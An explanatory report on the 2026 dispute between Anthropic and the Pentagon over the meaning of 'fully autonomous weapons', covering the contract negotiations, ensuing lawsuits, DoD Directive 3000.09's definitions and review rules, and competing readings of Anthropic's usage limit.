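# What "fully autonomous weapons" means in Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for the Pentagon

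## The dispute of February 2026 and the terms it turned on

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, failed to agree on what the military could use Claude for. The Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used in "fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both choosing a target and attacking it. On 27 February the government cut Anthropic off. Within hours OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a Pentagon deal with its own clause on autonomous weapons. The disagreement is puzzling because the Pentagon said it did not want weapons without human involvement either.

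### The sequence of events

American intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the two lawsuits Anthropic later brought. Neither side disputed most of the facts in it. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won awards of the same size, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. But *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, which Dorsey, Schwarz and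 colleagues wrote in the week the dispute came to a head, described Claude as the only AI model running on a number of the Pentagon's classified systems, where it supported intelligence work and operational planning.

Throughout this period, the Pentagon's users worked under a usage policy that was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always banned "lethal autonomous warfare". The wording of that ban matters so much because it was only a written commitment. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model.

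In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic that it would have to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses" (they also wrote "any lawful use" and "all lawful purposes"). Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. From early December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026, the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department in a memo to write "any lawful use" into all its contracts for AI services.

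By the court's chronology, the Pentagon demanded "all lawful purposes" months before the raid of 3 January 2026, in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In a popular account, which the Congressional Research Service retells from press reports, the demand came after the raid. The military had used Claude in the operation, Anthropic asked about that use, and officials began to fear that the company might try to block others. The raid probably hardened the Pentagon's position, since Michael later cited Anthropic's questions about it as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later appeals ruling, Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the break that he had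 no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut out a supplier whose products it considers a danger to its systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge in California later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first tredated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

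Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably, and that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He granted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but he did not think that today's most capable AI models were reliable enough to run fully autonomous ones.

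At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal that night.

The government then formally designated Anthropic a security risk on 3 March, and the letter reached the company on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close here". So even after the designation, at least one negotiator still thought that redrafting could settle the remaining differences.

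Anthropic sued on 9 March, in two courts. Anthropic (2026) explained in its petition to the federal appeals court in Washington that it had received two notices at once, each under a different law, and each law has its own route to a judge. In December 2026 the company has won one case and is losing the other:

- In California, the district court ruled on 27 August that the designation under a Pentagon procurement statute was unlawful, and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.
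- In Washington, the appeals court upheld the second designation on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a broader supply chain law of 2018. That ruling, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported, lets the Pentagon go on removing Claude and bar it from defense work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the request was still pending in late November.

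### From finding a target to striking it

The argument over weapons is hard to follow without knowing what happens before a weapon is fired. American doctrine divides an attack on a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A person or machine notices a possible target, pins down its location and follows it. The remaining steps are deciding whether to attack it and with what, carrying out the attack, and checking the result.

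Definitions of autonomous weapons reduce this sequence to two or three verbs. The draft text before the United Nations talks on such weapons, which Dorsey and colleagues quote, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The Pentagon's own policy, DoD Directive 3000.09, uses only "select and engage", meaning to choose what to attack and then attack it. Both definitions depend on the later steps, so software can do much of the earlier work and still fall outside them as long as a person chooses the target.

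A good deal of software already does that work. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the Pentagon was reportedly using AI in the war with Iran to generate hundreds of target recommendations, locate and rank the targets, and evaluate whether striking them would be legal. Lawyers call such tools decision-support systems and treat them separately from weapons. Governments have spent about a decade at the UN arguing over weapons that fire by themselves, and have paid far less attention to these tools.

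The shorthand for a person's role describes where they stand in relation to a loop. It can be applied, for example, to an armed drone that searches a valley for rocket launchers.

- **In the loop:** the drone spots a launcher and sends back a picture. Nothing more happens until an operator approves that attack.
- **On the loop:** the drone attacks by itself, while an operator watches and can call it off.
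- **Out of the loop:** somebody launches the drone, and from then on it finds and hits launchers with no further part for a person to play.

The Congressional Research Service treats the last of these as the same thing as "full autonomy".

These labels describe a person's position in the decision process, not how much that person contributes. If a drone takes three seconds from spotting a launcher to firing, an operator on the loop has almost no time to intervene. An operator in the loop can also contribute little, by approving whatever appears on the screen. The Brennan Center cites media investigations that found Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets in Gaza, partly because their analysts were under immense pressure to approve them quickly.

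A weapon with nobody in the loop still depends on human decisions. Somebody chose the valley where the drone would operate, judged that there were no villagers in it, and launched the drone. The Pentagon counts such decisions toward its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On the Congressional Research Service's reading, a commander can meet that standard by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. This affects how to read everything the parties said in February. "No weapons without human involvement" could mean that a person must approve each attack, or only that a person must have launched the weapon, which is true of almost every weapon ever built.

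### A model on a server and software in a munition

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of data that produces text or carries out tasks on request. Models of this size normally run on racks of servers, not inside a weapon such as a missile. The Pentagon's most visible use of Claude was in the Maven Smart System, a program built mainly by the data company Palantir that searches satellite images, drone footage, social media and other data for people and objects of interest. According to the Brennan Center, Claude sped up the analysis of targets there, produced other kinds of intelligence and simulated battlefield scenarios.

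Guidance software, by contrast, runs on a small computer in the missile or drone, reads the camera or radar, and corrects the course many times a second. It has to be fast and keep working when the enemy jams the radio. The drone maker Anduril puts its own AI in its aircraft, which can navigate hostile areas, communicate with one another and potentially strike targets with little or no human involvement. Engineers call running a model on the device itself "edge deployment", and OpenAI emphasizes it in its account of the dispute.

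In its briefing, as updated on 21 April 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude, or any other frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems), within an autonomous weapon. Much of this work is classified, so such use could have gone unreported. Still, the two sides split over a use that neither had shown to exist. The use that press reports did describe, help with choosing targets, continued under the old contract terms.

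A language model on a server could still be part of an autonomous weapon. Given access to other software, Claude can act as an agent, carrying out a series of steps without a person directing each one. For example, a model in a data center could process video from twenty drones, pick the targets and send each drone its orders by radio. No AI model would be on board the drones, and no person would choose the targets. Whether that counts as using the model "in" a weapon, "directing" one, or neither depends on the contract.

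By the end of February, all three parties were on record against weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic had given up its government business over the point, OpenAI had put a clause about it in its contract, and the Pentagon had said it did not want such weapons. Yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI on the same day it expelled Anthropic. They may have disagreed about which weapons the words cover, what a person has to do to count as involved, who gets to decide, or whether that decision can change later. The Pentagon's own directive is the place to start, since it predates both companies' terms.

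## What the Pentagon's own directive defines and requires

DoD Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by who selects the target, directs designers to leave room for human judgment, and requires some autonomous weapons to pass two rounds of approval by senior officials. It does not ban fully autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, though people often believe it does one or the other, including people inside the Pentagon.

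The Pentagon first issued the policy in November 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023 with the version in force during the dispute, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Directive is an internal order, not a law, and it applies only to the Department of Defense, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out, so it would not cover an armed drone operated by the CIA. The White House has since told the Pentagon to review and update the Directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

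The superseded version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), still circulates and is easy to quote by mistake. It uses "human operator" and "human-supervised" where the 2023 text uses "operator" and "operator-supervised". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also uses "human operator" when quoting the current definitions. Dropping "human" doesn't change the meaning, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, but other differences between the versions do matter, including the waiver rule.

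### Who selects the target

Under the Directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Semi-autonomous weapon systems are "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The two kinds differ in whether the system or an operator selects the target, but both may steer themselves and strike long after the operator has lost contact with them.

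An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one that operators can stop before it does unacceptable damage. The Directive treats it as a kind of autonomous weapon because the machine still chooses the targets. The Congressional Research Service instead contrasts such weapons with autonomous ones.

With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator must keep control of the decision to select targets. The weapon's software may find, track and identify possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, determine when to fire and guide the munition to the target.

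The meaning of selecting a target depends on the term "specific target group". The Directive defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes "a general class of targets or a specific type of target". Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft spots eight tanks on a road, and an officer launches a swarm of drones at that column. The drones are semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. If the officer instead sends the same drones, running the same code, to search the valley and destroy any tank of that model, the drones are autonomous.

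Just Security describes a version of this case in which the column has broken up and the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether drones that then hunt for the tanks one by one are still attacking the group that the officer chose. The Directive sets no limit on how far a group can disperse, or for how long, before it stops being that group. This matters because a generous reading would let drones do a good deal of independent searching and still count as semi-autonomous, which would exempt them from the senior review.

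The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by how its users intend to use it. A drone that can choose its own targets, but that the military intends to use only against targets a person has chosen, therefore seems to fit both definitions. For the purposes of the review, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if the military doesn't intend it to work autonomously in any of its modes.

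The Directive's treatment of homing missiles shows how much its classifications depend on intent and procedure. Some "fire and forget" missiles lock on only after launch, when the seeker switches on in flight and the missile homes in on what it finds. The Directive classes them as semi-autonomous so long as crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The missile itself may be unable to distinguish the ship the pilot intended to hit from one that has since sailed into view.

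The directive's definition does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States said it wrote the definition after surveying its own weapons, and meant it to describe systems such as Aegis and Phalanx, which have defended ships against missiles for decades. It compared the type of algorithm to the type of rocket fuel, which makes no difference under the law of war. A weapon run by a large language model is therefore in the same category as one run by a radar program from 1980 if both select and engage targets on their own.

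The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. The 2023 revision also excluded autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which is why it matters whether targeting software counts as part of a weapon.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The Directive's central requirement is that the military design both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define that phrase. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 policy, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the revision left the requirement's wording unchanged and that it had been a centerpiece of the American position at the UN.

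The Directive turns this into fairly concrete tasks for designers. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the weapon's state, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. The relevant staff must also be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources, a demand that Scharre connected with the opacity of deep neural networks. A model like Claude, which is such a network, would have difficulty meeting this demand.

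Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire). The military services must train operators and certify that they understand the weapon well enough to exercise judgment. Commanders may use it only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval.

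A commander can do all of this before launch. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks, gives the example of an autonomous weapon programmed to stay within the boundaries of an enemy headquarters complex. Everything inside those boundaries is part of a legitimate target, much as it would be for artillery. The commander exercises human judgment by deciding that the complex is a lawful target and sending the weapon there, and nobody has to approve what it hits once it arrives.

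The United States gave reasons for leaving the standard loose. At the UN in April 2016, the American delegate, Michael Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, argued against the rival phrase "meaningful human control", which many delegations found subjective. He said that people shape what a weapon does throughout its development and use, not only at the moment of attack, and that "judgment" captured this better. According to Reaching Critical Will, which reports on disarmament talks, the US delegation also said at that meeting that there was no "one size fits all" standard. In another 2016 statement, summarized by Just Security, the United States presented the vagueness as deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates.

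In its 2018 paper, the United States argued that less human involvement may be appropriate for defensive guns, because they can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. It also distinguished judgment over the use of force from control over the weapon. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike the machine recommends has full control but exercises hardly any judgment. Automation can also free an operator from routine tasks to think about the wider situation. The paper called the standard "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" whose programming makes targeting "decisions".

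The button example is a good argument against treating approval of each strike as sufficient, but a weaker one against treating it as necessary, since an operator could have both the time to think and the final say. The flexible standard also sets no minimum for human judgment. Reaching Critical Will complained in 2016 that the United States had not made clear how much judgment an individual attack needed, and the 2023 text did not clarify this. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised Directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Opponents of these weapons are not the only critics. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph from the US Army War College Press, urged the Pentagon to define clearly what appropriate human judgment means throughout an engagement, and to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

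One provision comes close to requiring an off switch. The Directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, and under one of these, "governable", the military must be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behavior. It is unclear how this applies to a missile that nobody can recall, though a weapon that ends its own attack when something goes wrong might satisfy it. The principle does not require a person to approve the targets of a weapon that is working as intended.

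Some people still believe the Directive requires a human in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a statement from the 2026 dispute that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the Directive. Michael Horowitz (2025), a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote it, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was intentional. He attributed the confusion to mixing up two different loops. A person always authorizes the use of force in an operation, but that does not mean a person approves each shot. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because a separate 2022 policy committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for decisions on their use.

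### The senior review

The first step is to work out whether a weapon needs senior review at all. The Directive exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases with people in them, or ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard, from sudden or overwhelming attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
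- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (some forms of jamming, for instance) against equipment

The defensive weapons on the list may select only "materiel", which Scharre explains as equipment and not people. Aircraft and vehicles count as equipment. So any autonomous weapon that selects people as targets has to go through senior review, even if an operator supervises it, though the reviewers may approve it.

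The 2023 revision widened these exemptions. Scharre reads the old text as requiring a defensive weapon to be in the same place as the people it protected, who could then shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new text drops that condition and also lets the military put a supervised defensive system on an uncrewed ship without special approval. Scharre noticed that systems on crewed ships and bases are restricted to local defense against urgent or massed attacks, but those on uncrewed ships are not.

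The 2023 text is clearer about weapons that could start choosing targets after losing communications. The 2012 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms applied only if the weapon would not start selecting new targets for itself when communications failed. The 2023 text replaces that condition with a rule that a weapon with any intended autonomous mode needs review, which would cover a drone designed to begin choosing targets when the enemy jams its radio link.

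Weapons outside the exemptions need approval before formal development, which begins roughly when a project moves from maturing its technology to engineering a weapon. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. The under secretary for research and engineering was Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Amodei over Anthropic's contract. If the Pentagon had wanted to develop a non-exempt autonomous weapon around Claude, he would have helped decide whether it met the standard.

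At this stage the three officials mostly judge a design and a set of plans. They verify that the weapon will allow appropriate human judgment, that it will keep its attacks within the intended time and area, and that its targeting logic accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets. They also check the plans for testing and for following the AI principles, and they need to see a preliminary legal review.

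The second round comes before the weapon is fielded, or made available for operational use. For this round, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary. Reviewers must verify that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Training must be in place, along with monitoring for changes in the environment or in the weapon's data that could cause failures. Lawyers must have completed their review.

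A weapon must go through both rounds of review again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to take it outside what the officials approved. Scharre considered this requirement one of the most consequential additions of 2023. A weapon that used a frequently updated AI model could need repeated reviews, although the Directive does not define how much change is substantial.

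Research, prototypes and experiments come before the first review. Horowitz wrote that nothing in the Directive regulates them. That is slightly too strong, because the policy's text also covers design and testing. A prototype is also not exempt once troops start using it in operations, because the Directive counts that as fielding regardless of how the weapon reached them.

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon within the Directive's scope, including those that skip the senior review, must undergo rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic trials, including a search for unanticipated emergent behavior. Testers must also probe its resistance to cyberattack. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that the AI is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data. Later changes require more testing to make sure that critical safety features have not been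 degraded.

The Directive sets no minimum thresholds for risk or reliability, though the research under secretary is supposed to oversee setting them. The measures must "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, which Scharre noted is softer than the 2012 wording, which required them to "ensure" it. Minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. Anthropic objected in February that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's policy treats reliability as a serious concern, but the Pentagon's own testers and reviewers decide whether a weapon is reliable enough.

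The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the under secretaries involved or the vice chairman asks. The 2012 text did not allow a waiver of the legal review, but the 2023 waiver covers everything in the section on senior review, including the legal check there. A waiver removes the senior officials' verification, but the duties to test the weapon and to conduct a legal review when acquiring it still apply, because they also appear elsewhere in the Directive. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

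This procedure does not rule out any type of weapon. Meier told the UN in 2016 that the policy "neither encourages nor prohibits" lethal autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that the revised policy still did not forbid them. The closest thing to a prohibition is the requirement to keep attacks within a given time and area, which Scharre took to mean that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that roams without limits.

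The Directive names the people who must approve a weapon and lists what they must check, but it does not show whether any offensive autonomous weapon has passed this review. It therefore does not support Just Security's reading that the US military does not currently authorize the deployment of such weapons. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public confirmation by senior officials that the United States had developed lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them.

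### Horowitz's account of the policy

Horowitz commented widely on the policy during the dispute, most fully in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider for the newsletter ChinaTalk. He began with old weapons because he thinks people underestimate how much autonomy militaries already use. Around forty militaries have had autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

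His first example was the Phalanx, a large Gatling gun that protects ships. Sailors normally control it, but if more missiles are coming in than they can handle, an operator can switch on an algorithm that finds and shoots down the missiles automatically. His second was a radar-guided missile. A pilot believes an enemy radar is in a certain place and fires. Some distance out, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and the pilot doesn't know whether the radar is on the roof of a school.

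Horowitz classes the missile as semi-autonomous and the Phalanx, in automatic mode, as autonomous, even though the sailor can switch off the Phalanx and the pilot can do nothing about the missile after launch. The Directive's categories depend on whether a person selected the target, so they are a poor guide to how much control anyone has after firing begins.

Horowitz then turned to more recent capabilities. A loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area until it finds something to attack, can carry an algorithm trained to recognize Russian tanks. It checks one image after another until it finds a match, then strikes. Some Ukrainian drones have a more limited version that guides them to their target without an operator if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometer. In his 2025 article, Horowitz made the same argument about a future air-to-air missile with AI targeting. A commander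 authorizes the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and nobody can overrule it afterward. He argued that this is also true of missiles already in service, and that the only difference is a smarter seeker.

The comparison is a good argument that weapons that can't be called back are not new, but it gives too little attention to the Directive's dividing line, which is whether a person or the weapon selects the target. A pilot who fires at a radar has a particular radar in mind, even if the missile may find another. A commander who sends out a munition to look for Russian tanks has chosen only a type of target, and the munition selects the tank. The United States told the UN in 2024 that relying on a weapon to select and engage targets makes it "fundamentally different from other weapons".

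Horowitz considers some of these weapons more plausible than others. His rule of thumb is that autonomy works best on a "clean" battlefield. Recognizing enemy ships or aircraft is fairly easy. He expected an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight because it would meet so many different situations, and judging whether a person is a combatant is harder still. These are limits of the technology, not the policy, which would let the Pentagon field any of these weapons that passed review.

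Horowitz told Schneider that what keeps people involved in decisions to use force "has nothing to do with the Pentagon's directive". The Directive governs how the military develops and fields weapons. Separate Pentagon rules on the use of force, tied to treaty obligations, govern the decision to attack. They require commanders and operators to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone. Horowitz somewhat overstates the separation, since the Directive also requires the people who use these weapons to obey the law of war. But he is right that repealing the Directive would leave those legal duties in place.

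Schneider asked what good such rules would do if a secretary of defense told commanders to kill everyone on a boat and no inspector general remained to object. Horowitz replied that the problem would then be that the Pentagon wasn't following the law, which would be a reason not to do business with it at all rather than an argument about autonomous weapons. The reply is logically sound but offers a supplier little reassurance. A company that mostly trusts the Pentagon might still reasonably want a written limit on the one use where a mistake would be worst.

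Horowitz firmly distinguishes autonomous weapons from other military AI. He considers a tool like Maven decision support because it does not itself select and engage targets. He worries more about senior leaders trusting such tools too much than about rogue drones. The same distinction explains his sympathy for separating models in the cloud from models on the device. He argued that an autonomous weapon has to work when the enemy has cut its communications, so a model that can run only on remote servers "almost by definition" cannot power one.

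That is true of engineering in a war with heavy jamming, but it isn't the Directive's definition. Under that definition, what matters is whether the weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and an operator is a person, not a server. Drones that get their targets by radio from a model in a data center have a working data link, but no person has selected what they attack.

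Horowitz thought Anthropic was probably right that large language models are not ready to run autonomous weapons. He found it hard to imagine such a weapon passing the Pentagon's review, partly because nobody has worked out how to test these models for uses where failure kills people. He told NBC News that the algorithms for lethal autonomous weapons would be "more bespoke than Claude's", a remark reproduced in Salisbury CND's *PWH Faculty Director Michael C. Horowitz In the News* (2026). As far as he knew, the Pentagon had not been asking for a weapon of this kind. But he criticized Anthropic for using the term "fully autonomous weapons" in its objection. The Directive does not use the term, and in his view "nobody knows what they mean".

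## What Anthropic's limit prohibits

Anthropic's limit prohibits the use of Claude in weapons that choose and attack targets with no person in the loop. It allows Claude in weapons with less autonomy. Anthropic presented the limit as applying to today's models, not as permanent. The wording doesn't make clear whether the limit covers weapons that attack on their own but have a supervisor who can stop them, such as the Phalanx gun in automatic mode.

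Amodei defined "fully autonomous weapons", though only in parentheses, so Horowitz's remark that nobody knows what Anthropic means by the term is a little harsh.

### The definition and the word "entirely"

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both "selecting and engaging targets". It calls partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy.

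A weapon falls under this definition only if it automates both selecting and engaging targets and leaves people out entirely. The limit doesn't apply if a pilot picks out a truck and the drone then steers itself into it, because a person selected the target. It also doesn't apply if Claude picks the truck and an officer orders the strike, because a person decided on the attack. On the plain wording, that is true even if the officer looked at the screen only briefly.

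"Entirely" is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it would cover almost nothing, because people plan and launch every operation. Heather Roff, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses and the main author of the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, made this point on WBUR's 2 March radio program *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails*. She said that if Amodei meant a system that launches itself and decides one day to go to war, she knew of no military that had one. Planners, lawyers and targeting specialists all work on an attack before a weapon is launched.

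Amodei probably meant the loop that runs after launch, while the weapon searches for a target. He can hardly have meant a weapon that no military would want, because he thought that America's adversaries might field fully autonomous weapons and that the United States might need them too.

Amodei's Ukrainian example leaves unclear where partial autonomy ends, because he didn't specify which kind of drone he meant. Some Ukrainian drones steer themselves over the last stretch to a target chosen by a pilot, and the Directive would class those as semi-autonomous. But Roff also named drones in Ukraine among the systems that can attack when their recognition software classifies an object as the right kind of target. Roff found the line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous "really unclear".

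### A supervisor who can only stop the weapon

Suppose Claude controlled a ship's defensive gun. Claude would choose which incoming objects to shoot and fire at them, while a sailor watched and could switch the system off.

Read literally, the limit does not cover this gun, because a sailor who can stop it is not out of the loop entirely. Other descriptions by Amodei and Anthropic support this reading. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, recorded hours after Hegseth's announcement on 27 February, Amodei talked about "weapons that fire without any human involvement". Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 March, describes the forbidden use as lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight", and a sailor who watches the gun and can stop it is surely overseeing it. The complaint also cites an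 NBC News report of 25 February in which Anthropic said that the military could use its AI for missile defense. That statement suggests the same reading but does not settle it, because much of missile defense is tracking and planning, in which the software fires nothing.

On a stricter reading, Anthropic's limit prohibits a weapon that the sailor can only interrupt, because she neither chooses the target nor decides to fire. Amodei told CBS News that he was concerned about drones operating without human soldiers deciding "who to target, who to shoot at", and he defended the right of officers to make decisions about war themselves.

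Anthropic's reasons for the limit also support the stricter reading. If Claude might mistake an airliner for a missile, a supervisor with three seconds to notice the error offers little protection. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in a 2026 policy paper that such supervision breaks down in realistic conditions because operators have little time and tend to trust the machine, so they approve its decisions without really reviewing them. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for defensive systems that cannot wait that long.

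The literal reading would probably prevail in a contract dispute, because "entirely" and "any" are strong words. If Anthropic had wanted a person to approve every attack, it could have written that in one line. Commentators often attributed that stronger demand to Anthropic, although Amodei's definition does not include it. Fortune (2026), for example, described Anthropic as insisting on a human in the loop who makes the final life-or-death decisions.

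### The contract and the usage policy

The Pentagon worked under a government addendum to Anthropic's general usage policy. In its complaint, Anthropic paraphrased the addendum instead of quoting it, and asserted that the policy "by its terms" had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. Anthropic did not define "autonomous" or "oversight" when it described the limit there.

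The general policy doesn't supply a definition either, because its ban is much broader. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) that took effect on 12 November forbids customers to develop or operate software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", or to mount weapons on drones. An ordinary customer may not use Claude to aim a gun, even if people approve the shot. The policy does not use the phrase "lethal autonomous warfare". This version is newer than the dispute, but Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. The earlier text, which the archive site ConductAtlas began tracking in March, already banned designing "weaponization and delivery processes".

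The policy lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authority if the company judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The Pentagon got permission to use Claude in military operations through such an arrangement, so the general ban is only the starting point for the two sides' negotiations.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets a standard of human control for ordinary machinery, but the standard does not extend to weapons, which the policy bans separately. When Claude's output moves equipment that could injure someone, such as an unarmed drone, and nobody approves each action, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. Anthropic evidently thinks an operator on the loop is enough for such equipment. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services, whereas a main military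 attraction of autonomy is that a drone can carry on after the enemy has jammed its link.

Anthropic's wording also varies on what Claude would have to be doing for the limit to apply. Amodei wrote that today's systems are not reliable enough to "power" these weapons. A day later, Anthropic wrote "used in" in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. In the complaint, the company doubted that Claude would be safe "if used to support lethal autonomous warfare", which could cover much more. Claude would support such warfare by writing the code for a drone's seeker, even if no copy of Claude were running when the drone attacked.

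"Warfare" also fits better than "weapons" for a model in a data center that picks targets and radios them to a fleet of drones. But "lethal" might narrow the limit. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles kills nobody if it works properly, so it could count as a fully autonomous weapon without counting as lethal autonomous warfare.

Neither Amodei's statements and interview nor the complaint's account of the limit defines the term more exactly than the parenthesis does. That definition lacks detail for a term on which an agreement worth up to $200 million came to depend.

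### What would lift the limit

Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its two restrictions. In its statement of 27 February, it called mass surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights. It objected to fully autonomous weapons because, it said, current models are not reliable enough and would endanger American troops and civilians. Amodei did not oppose such weapons on principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and told CBS News that Anthropic was "not categorically against" them.

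He did not name an error rate that would satisfy him or a test that Claude would have to pass. He said that Anthropic is a good judge of what its own models can do reliably, so presumably the company would decide when the models were ready. The Directive leaves that decision to the Pentagon, so the two sides disagree about who decides, even if both would accept the same evidence.

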